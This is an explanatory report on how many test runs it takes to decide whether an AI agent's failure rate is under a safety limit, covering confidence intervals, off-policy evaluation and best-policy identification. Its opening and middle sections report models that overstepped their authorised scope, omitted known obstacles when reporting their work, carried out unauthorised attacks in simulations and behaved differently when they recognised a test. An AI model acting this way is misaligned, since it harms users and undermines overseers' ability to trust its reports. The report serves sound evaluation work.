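# How many samples it takes to decide whether an AI system passes a safety threshold

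## What is being decided, and what counts as a sample?

A safety threshold is a stated limit on how often an AI system may fail in a specified way, or on how low its average performance may fall, if its developer is to release it or a regulator is to let it stay in use. Testers cannot observe the true failure rate directly, so they run the system on a finite number of tasks, count the failures, and infer whether the true rate is above or below the limit. They may pass a system that exceeds the limit or fail one that meets it, and more runs make either error less likely. Statisticians call the number of observations needed for a stated chance of error the sample complexity. When a single run of an AI agent takes hours, this number determines whether the test is practical.

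On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it tells users what it has done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

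OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By then, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts, it had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the document of test results that OpenAI published with the model. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. So OpenAI held back one model partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released another that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a measure of reporting. Both decisions may have been right, since the later problem may have been smaller or OpenAI may have judged it less dangerous. But outsiders cannot check this, because Jain mentioned a bar without saying where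 it was set, and the press accounts of the September decision give no failure rate or number of runs.

### One agent and one limit

A coding agent is a simpler case. It is a language model that reads a repository of program code, edits files, runs commands and reports back to the user. It fails if it does something outside the scope that the user authorised, such as changing a file it was told to leave alone. The probability p that one task ends in such a failure is unknown. The agent passes if p is below a threshold p0, here 1%.

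In the theory behind such questions, the thing under test is a policy, a rule for how a system acts in each situation. The agent's policy is the model together with its prompt, tools and settings. If the developer rewrites the prompt, the agent has a different policy with its own failure rate p. The value of a policy is its average score over the situations it meets. If a task scores 1 when it ends without a failure and 0 otherwise, the value is 1 − p, so "failure rate below 1%" and "value above 99%" are the same condition.

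A threshold can be the performance of an existing system rather than a round number. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that has run for so long that its owner knows its value well, and a proposed replacement has to beat that value. A new model can be compared with its predecessor in the same way, but the less safe the predecessor was, the less strict the threshold will be.

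The gap is the distance between the true rate and the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, an agent with p = 0.5% has a gap of 0.5 percentage points, and an agent with p = 0.9% has a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the gap. Where several policies compete, the gap is the distance between the best one and a rival. Ariu and colleagues leave out the case in which the value lies exactly on the threshold. The gap is then zero, and no number of samples could separate the two answers.

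A sample is one observation that the tester collects. For the coding agent, it is one whole run on one task, which a human or program judges to be a failure or not. Real judges make mistakes, but for now we assume this one does not. OpenAI used the same unit when it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for the GPT-6 Astra system card. Other units are possible, so a failure rate means little unless the tester states the unit. If the agent issues 100 commands per task and each command independently has a 1% chance of overstepping, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of its tasks contain a failure. This agent would just meet a limit of 1% per command, but if the limit were 1% per task, its failure rate would be about 63 times that limit. The multi-step theory of Ariu and colleagues uses a still smaller unit, a single transition, in which the tester picks a state and an action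 and observes which state comes next.

A false pass means passing an agent whose p is above 1%, and a false fail means failing one whose p is below 1%. The error probability, δ, is the largest chance of a wrong answer that the tester will accept. The tester can set one δ for both errors or a separate one for each, such as 1% for a false pass and 10% for a false fail. Ariu and colleagues require a procedure that is certain to stop eventually and that answers wrongly with probability at most δ, whatever the truth is. They define its sample complexity as the average number of samples it draws before stopping.

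δ describes the test procedure over many uses, though it is easy to misread as a statement about the particular agent being tested. If a laboratory submits a hundred agents that are all over the limit, a test with δ = 5% will pass at most five of them on average, and every agent that passes will be unsafe. The probability that a particular passed agent is safe also depends on the mix of agents submitted, which δ does not take into account.

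### Three questions about the same agent

Suppose the developer has twenty versions of the coding agent, each with a different prompt. Policy identification means finding the version that fails least often. The chosen version must be the best, or within a stated margin of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Policy evaluation means estimating p for one version, with a margin of error, for example 0.6% give or take 0.2 percentage points. Policy testing means deciding only whether one version's p is below the 1% limit, so the output is "pass" or "fail".

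Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. The best of twenty versions may still fail on 3% of tasks. An interval from 0.4% to 1.3% is a respectable evaluation, but it doesn't settle whether to release the agent, because the limit lies inside it. An agent that passes could have a failure rate of 0.9% or 0.01%, and an insurer pricing its mistakes would want to know which. Testing requires less information than evaluation, so it can take fewer samples, though how many fewer depends on the gap.

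Jain's remark about a bar concerns testing. The report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor compares two policies, which is closer to identification with two candidates. That comparison doesn't show whether either model is under a sensible limit, because both could be under it or both over it.

### How much one run is worth

The simplest model of the test treats the runs as independent yes/no trials, each with the same probability p of failure. Independence means that, once p is known, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the next. Some tasks may carry no risk of failure and others a risk of 30%, but p is still the same for every run if the tester draws each task at random from the pool that the agent will meet in use. The runs are not independent if all the tasks come from one repository with a misleading note about permissions, since an agent that misreads the note once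 will probably misread it again. A hundred such runs provide less information than a hundred independent ones. Running the same task a hundred times has a similar defect, because it shows only how the agent behaves on that task.

How much evidence does one independent run give? Say the true rate is 0.5% and the tester wants to rule out 1%. A failure is half as probable at 0.5% as at 1%, so each failure favours the wrong hypothesis by a factor of two. A clean run is 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, times as probable at 0.5%, so it favours the right one, very slightly. Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up from run to run. The average amount per run, when the true rate is 0.5%, is

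0.005 × ln(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) ≈ −0.00347 + 0.00501 ≈ 0.0015.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true distribution from the alternative. It measures how fast evidence accumulates for the true distribution over the alternative. Here the evidence accumulates slowly: after 2,000 runs the expected total is about 3.1, so a typical record is about 22 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, each run would give on average more than four times as much evidence against 1% as it does at 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.9%, each run would give only about a thirtieth as much as at 0.5%, which is why it takes so many runs to judge an agent close to the limit.

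All of this also assumes stationarity, meaning that the distribution that produces the samples does not change during the test or afterwards. This requires the developer to keep the same model, prompt and tools, and users to bring the same mixture of tasks. Two thousand runs of GPT-6.1 Astra would not count as samples of GPT-6.2 Astra. A subtler problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported more signs of such evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

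### Who sets the limit

Someone has to decide, before seeing the results, that one overstep in a hundred tasks is tolerable, given how much harm an overstep does and how useful the agent is. That 1% limit cannot be derived from a count of failures. A developer who observes 12 failures in 1,000 runs and then sets the limit at 1.5% has chosen the limit to fit the agent's results.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a certification scheme on this separation. In Stage One, a competent authority publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs within which it must hold. (This report writes p0 for the acceptable failure probability, which they call δ, and δ for the accepted error, which they call α.) In Stage Two, the developer samples the system's behaviour and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets its certificate if and only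 if this bound does not exceed the acceptable failure probability. They compare Stage One to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts the accidents that still happen at that speed, and to the aviation industry's figure of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. They write that no major jurisdiction has yet set such a figure for AI.

The separation is persuasive, but Levy and Perl do not include the accepted error δ, which affects the sample size, among the things that the authority must set. They concede that there is always some chance that a certified system is over the limit and say that regulators must accommodate it, but how large that chance may be is as much a value judgment as the limit is. A false pass puts an agent that exceeds its authority into users' repositories, so if the developer chooses δ, it decides how often the public bears that mistake. A false fail keeps a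 useful tool from users, and for a given number of runs the tester can reduce one of these risks only by raising the other.

A stricter limit on unauthorised actions may leave more work unfinished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would act without authorisation. OpenAI can use statistics to work out how many runs it needs to check a given limit, but not to decide where to set the limit.

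Stage Two is the weaker half of the proposal, at least for language models. The tool that Levy and Perl recommend makes small random changes to an input, records the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer, and assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails for language models when the changes are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The coding agent's yes/no counts do not require this assumption. Levy and Perl also say that a certificate lapses once the conditions of use differ materially from the test conditions.

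Their worked example, an automatic emergency brake, shows why the unit matters. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, but Stage Two yields a probability of misclassification per altered image, and they compare the two without converting. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow one misread image in roughly 9,000 hours, while the aviation limit allows one failure in a billion hours. Even the looser per-image limit is out of reach with the method they propose for computing the sample size in advance. That method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from the true value, and requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images at 99% confidence. They offer the example as a proof of concept, and it is best treated as one for the order of the two stages.

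### Why a percentage alone settles nothing

Published test results often give a percentage but no limit to compare it with. The UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios, without the company's standard safeguards, and counted how often they carried out an unauthorised attack on software suppliers. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, for which the institute used a smaller set of tests. These figures are worrying and they rank the models, but without a limit, no model has passed or failed. A ratio between two models is not enough to decide either. In its simulation on Codex tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. If the limit were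 1%, both models would fail if Sol's rate were 4%, and both would pass if it were 0.4%.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent announces that it failed on 0.5% of its test tasks. That could mean one failure in 200 runs or ten in 2,000. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would produce one failure or none in 200 runs about 40% of the time, so passing agents on that evidence would carry a high risk of a false pass. The same agent would produce ten or fewer failures in 2,000 runs only about 1% of the time. That is enough for a pass if the accepted chance of a false pass is 5%, but not if it is 0.1%. If the authority had set the limit at 0.1% instead of 1%, ten failures in 2,000 runs would be strong grounds to fail the agent, because an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would produce ten or more less than once in 20,000 such tests.

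## How many samples does it take to estimate how safe a system is?

Ten failures in 2,000 runs give the coding agent an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, but its true rate p will be somewhat higher or lower. The tester wants the observed rate p̂ to be within an accepted margin of error ε of p, except with probability δ, and has to work out how many runs, n, this takes.

### A count that works for any failure rate

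Hoeffding's inequality, which led Levy and Perl to their 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, gives an answer without any knowledge of p. Score each run X as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. For any positive number λ, the probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−λnε) times the n-th power of the average of e^(λ(X−p)). (The n-th power appears because the runs are independent, so their averages multiply.) Since X lies between 0 and 1, that average is never more than e^(λ²/8). The bound is therefore e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound applies to errors in the other direction, so the chance of missing p by ε or more either way is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

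n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and δ = 5%, this is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the count, to about 73,800. Keeping the one-point margin but cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the count only to about 26,500, so increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing accuracy.

A margin of one percentage point is also too coarse for an agent with a limit of 1%, because an estimate of 0.5% would be consistent with any rate from zero to 1.5%. By this formula, estimating the rate of an agent that fails on about 0.6% of its tasks to within the 0.2 points mentioned earlier would take 461,000 runs.

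### Rare failures

The formula asks for so many runs because it has to work even for an agent that fails half the time. The variance of one yes/no run is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only about 0.001 at p = 0.1%. Nearly all the runs of a rarely failing agent have the same result, so the average settles much sooner. When n is large, p̂ approximately follows a normal distribution, and the count becomes

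n ≈ z²p(1 − p)/ε²,

where z is 1.96 for δ = 5%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 points then takes 3.84 × 0.000999/0.00000025, or about 15,000 runs. Hoeffding's formula asks for 7.4 million. For the agent at 0.6%, the count falls from 461,000 to about 5,700.

| True failure rate | Margin (percentage points) | Runs by Hoeffding's formula | Runs by the variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 18,400 | 9,600 |
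| 1% | 0.5 | 73,800 | 1,520 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 7.4 million | 15,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 738 million | 154,000 |

A margin in percentage points measures absolute accuracy. In the last three rows, the margin is half the true rate, which is a relative accuracy of 50%. If the margin is a fixed fraction r of p, the formula becomes n ≈ z²(1 − p)/(r²p), so the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/p. This is because a tester has to see roughly the same number of failures whatever the rate, and rarer failures take more runs to collect. The expected number of failures is about 15 for a relative accuracy of 50% and about 380 for one of 10%. A normal approximation may be unreliable with only 15 expected failures, but an exact calculation for the 0.1% row gives about a 4% chance of missing the margin, slightly better than the 5% allowed.

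The formula that calls for fewer runs depends on p, which the tester is trying to estimate. A small pilot test can give a rough value, but a pilot with no failures gives very little information about p. The tester can instead keep running the agent until a preset number of failures has occurred. This roughly fixes the relative accuracy in advance but not the number of runs, and the test never ends if the agent never fails.

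### Why the size of the agent's world does not matter

Neither formula depends on how many situations the agent can meet or how many actions it can take. A coding agent can meet an astronomical number of different repositories and write any command, while a thermostat has perhaps a hundred states and two actions. If the tester scores each whole run as a failure or not, and both systems fail at the same rate, both need the same number of runs. This is because each run contributes a single 0 or 1, and the derivation used only the fact that these numbers are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

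When runs have scores rather than yes/no results, the number of runs needed also depends on the range of possible scores. If a run can earn anything from 0 to B points, Hoeffding's count for the same margin is B² times as large, so evaluating long runs can take more samples when the score adds up points over many steps. Each long run also takes more time. At two hours each, 18,400 runs would take one agent more than four years, or a hundred copies working in parallel about 15 days.

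What the tester gets for this is an average over the task pool. It doesn't show which kinds of task the agent fails on.

### Reusing the runs of another policy

A developer who has rewritten an agent's prompt may still have thousands of logged runs from the old version. Those logs contain information about what happens after each action, which can help estimate the new version's failure rate even though the old rate doesn't carry over. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's runs is called off-policy evaluation.

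The basic method gives each old run a weight according to how much more, or less, probable it would be under the new policy. The probability of a run is a product over its steps: the policy's probability of choosing the action, times the environment's probability of responding as it did. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the weight is

w = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

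where π(aₜ | sₜ) is a policy's probability of choosing action aₜ in state sₜ. The average of w × X over the old runs is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's failure rate.

This works only if, in each state, the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take, a condition called coverage. If the old prompt forbade the agent to delete branches and the agent never deleted any, no weighting of the old runs can show what happens once the new prompt allows it. This is a serious gap for a safety test, because the logs may not contain the kind of failure that the new prompt introduces.

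Even with full coverage, the weights vary widely in long runs. Suppose an agent has two options at every step, and the old policy chose each half the time while the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, to about 50 after 100 steps and 2,550 after 200. Dividing the number of logged runs by the average squared weight roughly gives the number of fresh runs they are worth. Ten thousand logged runs are worth about 200 fresh ones if each run has 100 steps, and about four if each has 200. For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, and an agent's run can contain many thousands.

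This problem is called the "curse of horizon", a name that comes from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the number of steps. Weighting the reward at each step only by the ratios up to that step can reduce the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill gave conditions under which it does in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), but found that it doesn't always do so when runs have a fixed length. This weighting can't help with the coding agent if the judge scores a run only at its end, because that single score is then weighted by the product of all the ratios.

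*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* has a better remedy, which is to weight each state and action by how often the two policies reach it instead of weighting whole runs. But those frequencies depend on how the environment responds, which the tester usually has to estimate, so the number of samples needed again depends on the number of states and actions. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, studied how much logged data it takes to estimate every transition probability in a system with d states and k actions. If the influence of past states fades quickly, the number of observed transitions has to be of order d²k. Under their weaker assumption about how it fades, the number rises to roughly d²k². With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten million or a hundred million transitions, before accounting for the desired accuracy. The logs must also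 visit every combination of state and action often enough.

A coding agent's state includes the repository's contents and everything the agent has read so far, so it will hardly ever be in the same state twice. Unless the new policy is very close to the old one or the runs are short, evaluating it with fresh runs will probably be more efficient than reusing old ones.

### What 50 clean runs establish

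With an expensive agent, the budget often decides the number of runs, and the tester then has to ask what they establish. Suppose the agent completes 50 runs without a failure. These are the 95% intervals for its failure rate by several methods:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Hoeffding | 0% | 19.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% | 7.1% |
| Wilson | 0% | 7.1% |
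| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.001% | 4.9% |

The normal approximation is the textbook formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It estimates the variance from the data, so when there are no failures, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 50 runs without a failure prove the agent never fails.

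Wilson's method uses the same approximation but leaves the unknown p in the variance. Its interval contains every p for which (p̂ − p)² is at most z²p(1 − p)/n. With p̂ = 0, the largest such value is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. The Clopper–Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities instead. An agent with failure rate p has no failures in 50 runs with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls below 2.5% when p exceeds 7.1%, so the upper limit is again 7.1%. The other 2.5% is reserved for errors at the lower end. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use the full 5%, which gives the usual rule for zero failures. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary.

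A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally probable, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two ends. Both are standard choices for someone who claims no prior knowledge. After 50 clean runs, the probability that the agent is under the 1% limit is 40% with the uniform prior, but more than two thirds with the Jeffreys prior. Because the choice of prior can change the conclusion when there are so few data, a developer should not be free to make that choice after seeing the results.

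Bayesian methods have an advantage when a run can end in more than two ways, for example harmlessly, with a minor overstep or with a serious one. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives simple formulas for the average score and its uncertainty in such cases. These formulas can include evidence from earlier tests.

### Bowyer and colleagues on small evaluations

The normal approximation is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to test how many results are enough. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 artificial test results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. This produced 80,000 data sets in all, and they repeated the exercise with five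 random seeds. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results repeatedly to see how much the average varies, also fell short of 95%. After a test with no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as the textbook formula does, because resampling 50 successes always gives 50 successes. Wilson's intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the stated 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative.

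They agree that the CLT is good enough when its assumptions hold, but point out that a tester can't easily know in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. To address the concern that Bayesian results depend on the prior, they also ran simulations in which the true rates came from a different distribution than the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the CLT.

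The normal approximation is less reliable for safety tests than Bowyer and colleagues' headline figure suggests. Their figure of 92.5% coverage for a 95% interval is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and only about one draw in a hundred has a failure rate below 1%. If an agent fails on exactly 1% of its tasks, 100 runs produce no failures 37% of the time, and the textbook interval then shrinks to the single point zero. Overall, the interval contains the true rate in only 63% of tests. A larger sample does not always fix this, because coverage for rare failures depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of runs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, coverage is again 63% with 1,000 runs and still only about 80% with 3,000, although Bowyer and colleagues consider the normal approximation appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples.

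Wilson's method stays close to its stated confidence on average, but it can also fall short at particular failure rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, citing its accuracy even with three runs and extreme success rates. But with 50 runs and a true failure rate of 0.35%, a single failure puts the whole 95% interval above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. This error makes the agent look worse than it is, so it leads to false fails rather than false passes. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found the textbook formula's behaviour "chaotic" and recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples.

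*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply, and reports a larger set of simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate and warns against the bootstrap. They disagree about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing, but Arawjo found that an older, simpler interval by Bonett and Price performed better in the worst cases and ran much faster, and that the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo's simulations of a single rate include failure rates down to 2%, which is closer to the rates in a safety test but still twice the coding agent's limit.

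All these comparisons assume independent runs, and correlated prompts can make an interval less reliable than a poor formula does. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew 100 mathematics problems from only ten templates and found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. For independent runs and a rare failure, Clopper–Pearson seems the safest choice for a release decision, despite its reputation for caution. An authority needs an upper limit that is reliable for the particular agent it is assessing, not just on average across agents with failure rates from 0% to 100%. After 50 runs without a failure, Clopper–Pearson is no more cautious than Wilson, since both give an upper limit of 7.1%. That is about seven times too high to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of its tasks.

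## How many samples does it take to find a good policy?

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has written ten prompts and wants the one with the lowest failure rate. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Pulling an arm corresponds to running the agent once with one of the prompts.

The simplest plan is to estimate every candidate so accurately that the best one stands out. If the best prompt fails 5 percentage points less often than any other, it is enough to estimate each rate to within 2.5 points. All ten estimates have to be right at once, so each can have only a tenth of the accepted error probability. With K candidates and a gap of Δ, Hoeffding's bound gives

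n = 2 ln(2K/δ) / Δ²

runs per candidate. For ten candidates and δ = 5%, that is 2 × 5.99/0.0025, or about 4,800 runs each and 48,000 in all. Estimating a single candidate to within 2.5 points takes about 2,950.

The number of candidates raises the total in two ways. Runs of one prompt provide no information about another, so the developer has to test each separately. More candidates also make it more likely that a mediocre one scores well by chance, which accounts for the logarithm. The gap matters even more, because halving it to 2.5 points quadruples the total to about 192,000. If two prompts are almost equally good, the developer may not care which one wins, so the usual remedy is to accept any candidate within a margin ε of the best. Gaps smaller than ε then no longer increase the total.

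### Dropping clear losers early

Running every prompt 4,800 times is wasteful if some are obviously bad. Say the best prompt fails on 10% of tasks, the second on 15% and the other eight on 35%. The developer can first run each prompt 1,337 times, enough to estimate all ten rates to within 5 points with 97.5% confidence, and then drop any prompt that looks more than 10 points worse than the leader. If the estimates are within their margins, this removes all eight bad prompts and keeps the best. Choosing between the remaining two takes about 4,060 fresh runs each, with the other 2.5% of the error probability allotted to this step. The total is about 21,500 runs, less than half of 48,000.

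The saving depends on some policies being clearly worse than the best one. If all nine other policies were only 5 points behind, the first round would probably remove none of them, and the two rounds together would take about 67,000 runs.

### The fewest runs that could suffice

How much could a cleverer procedure save? Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a lower limit. Let μ be the list of the candidates' true averages, and λ any other list under which a different candidate would be best. A procedure that is right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases must usually give different answers in the two, so its runs must provide enough evidence to tell μ from λ. If it runs candidate a an average of N_a times, and each run provides d(μ_a, λ_a) of evidence (the KL divergence), then

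Σ_a N_a d(μ_a, λ_a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where kl is the divergence between two yes/no distributions. The right-hand side is 2.65 for δ = 5% and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is very small. This must hold for every such λ, including the one that is hardest to rule out. The tester's best response is to divide the runs in the proportions w that make the hardest λ as easy to rule out as possible. The average total is therefore at least T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where

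1/T* = max_w min_λ Σ_a w_a d(μ_a, λ_a).

Garivier and Kaufmann call T* the characteristic time. The hardest λ always changes only the best candidate and one rival, moving them towards each other until they meet. At the optimal proportions, all the rivals are equally hard to rule out. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², T* lies between the sum of 2σ²/Δ_a² over the candidates and twice that sum, where Δ_a is candidate a's gap (for the best candidate, the gap to the runner-up). So no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the number of candidates and the squared gap.

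When nine rivals all trail the leader by 5 points and each run has the variance of a fair coin flip, T* is 3,200. The best plan gives a quarter of the runs to the leader and a twelfth to each rival. At δ = 5%, the lower limit is about 8,500 runs, less than a fifth of the uniform count. Runs are less noisy when failures are rare. Telling a coding agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks from one that fails on 1% takes at least about 6,200 runs in total, even though the gap is only half a point.

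### Track-and-stop

The optimal proportions depend on the true averages, which the tester doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, track-and-stop, estimates them as it goes along:

1. After t runs, calculate each candidate's average so far.
2. Calculate the proportions w that would be optimal if these averages were the true ones.
3. If any candidate has had fewer than about √t − K/2 runs, run the one with the fewest. Otherwise run the candidate that is furthest behind its target share.
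4. Compare the leader with each rival. The score for each comparison is the logarithm of how much better the data fit the hypothesis that the leader is ahead than the hypothesis that the rival is level or ahead.
5. If the lowest of these scores exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), stop and choose the leader. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The forced runs in step 3 protect a good candidate that had bad luck at the start. Without them, the algorithm might never run that candidate again and so never correct its low estimate. The stopping threshold includes t because the tester checks the results after every run and so has many chances to stop on a fluke.

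As δ approaches zero, the average number of runs track-and-stop needs approaches the lower limit. In simulations with four candidates whose success rates were 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, and δ = 10%, track-and-stop needed 4,052 runs on average, while an existing method that eliminates weaker candidates in rounds needed 9,590. Most of that improvement came from the stopping rule, since a version of the elimination method with a similar rule needed only 4,516. How the runs were divided among candidates mattered more in a second simulation, where one candidate succeeded 30% of the time and four others 18–21%. There, track-and-stop needed 1,406 runs and the improved elimination method needed 3,078.

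An optimality result for tiny δ can be a poor guide at 5%. With ten candidates, where the best one's nine rivals are all equally good, the threshold in step 5 would let the algorithm stop only after about 54,000 runs. That is more than the uniform count of 48,000, although the uniform count assumes that the tester knows the gap in advance. Garivier and Kaufmann also report that a much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), was still overcautious in simulation, though they had no proof that it was safe. It would reduce the total to about 17,000. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, supplied the missing guarantees for a fixed δ, both for the original algorithm and for a variant that accepts any of several correct answers.

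### When the agent acts over many steps

So far the developer has had a short list of candidates, but reinforcement learning theory usually covers every possible policy in a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in one of S states picks one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies that pick one fixed action for each state and step. The developer couldn't run them all but doesn't need to, because one observed transition provides information about every policy that takes that action in that state.

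The number of samples needed also depends on how the tester can collect transitions. A generative model is a simulator that the tester can start in any state with any action. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) contrasts this with the forward model, in which the tester can choose only the next action and must continue from whatever state the system reaches.

Theorists usually state the cost as a minimax rate, the number of samples that the best algorithm needs in the hardest environment of a given size. With a generative model, transition probabilities that stay the same at every step, and rewards that lose a fraction 1 − γ of their value per step, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of

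SAH³/ε²

transitions, apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). In the forward model with H steps per episode, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same expression, but it then counts whole episodes. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, researchers settled such limits only very recently, and not yet for every type of MDP.

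*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) bases its lower bound on a hard environment that shows where the factors come from. The agent chooses when to leave a starting state, moves down a tree to one of its end points and takes an action there. It then lands in a good state, which gives a reward at every remaining step, or a bad state, which gives none. Only one combination of time, end point and action makes the good state slightly more likely. There are on the order of SAH combinations, so the problem resembles a bandit with that many arms. Because the good state can give a total reward of up to about H, a difference of ε in value corresponds to a difference of only about ε/H in probability, which takes about H²/ε² tries per combination to detect.

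With 1,000 states, ten actions, 20 steps and an accuracy of 1 point out of a possible 20, the formula gives 80 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. Estimating the value of one given policy to the same accuracy takes only about 740 fresh episodes by Hoeffding's bound. So when the candidates include every possible policy, finding a good one can take far more episodes than evaluating a single policy. The coding agent has far too many possible states for the formula to be useful in planning a test, so its developer has to choose from a list of candidates.

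### Easier environments, and harder goals

Most environments are easier than the hardest one of their size. If a wrong action loses a lot of reward, a few tries may be enough to reveal it. Instance-dependent bounds account for this by using properties of the particular environment, especially its gap. In an MDP, the gap is the smallest loss from taking one wrong action in some state and acting optimally afterwards.

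*Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced the first rule for stopping once the samples identify the exact best policy. Earlier rules guaranteed only a nearly best policy, so they could find the best one only if the tester knew the smallest gap beforehand. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extended the lower-limit argument to the forward model. The lower limit is again ln(1/δ) multiplied by a characteristic time, but the tester can't divide the samples freely among states, because collecting many samples from a remote state requires many trips there.

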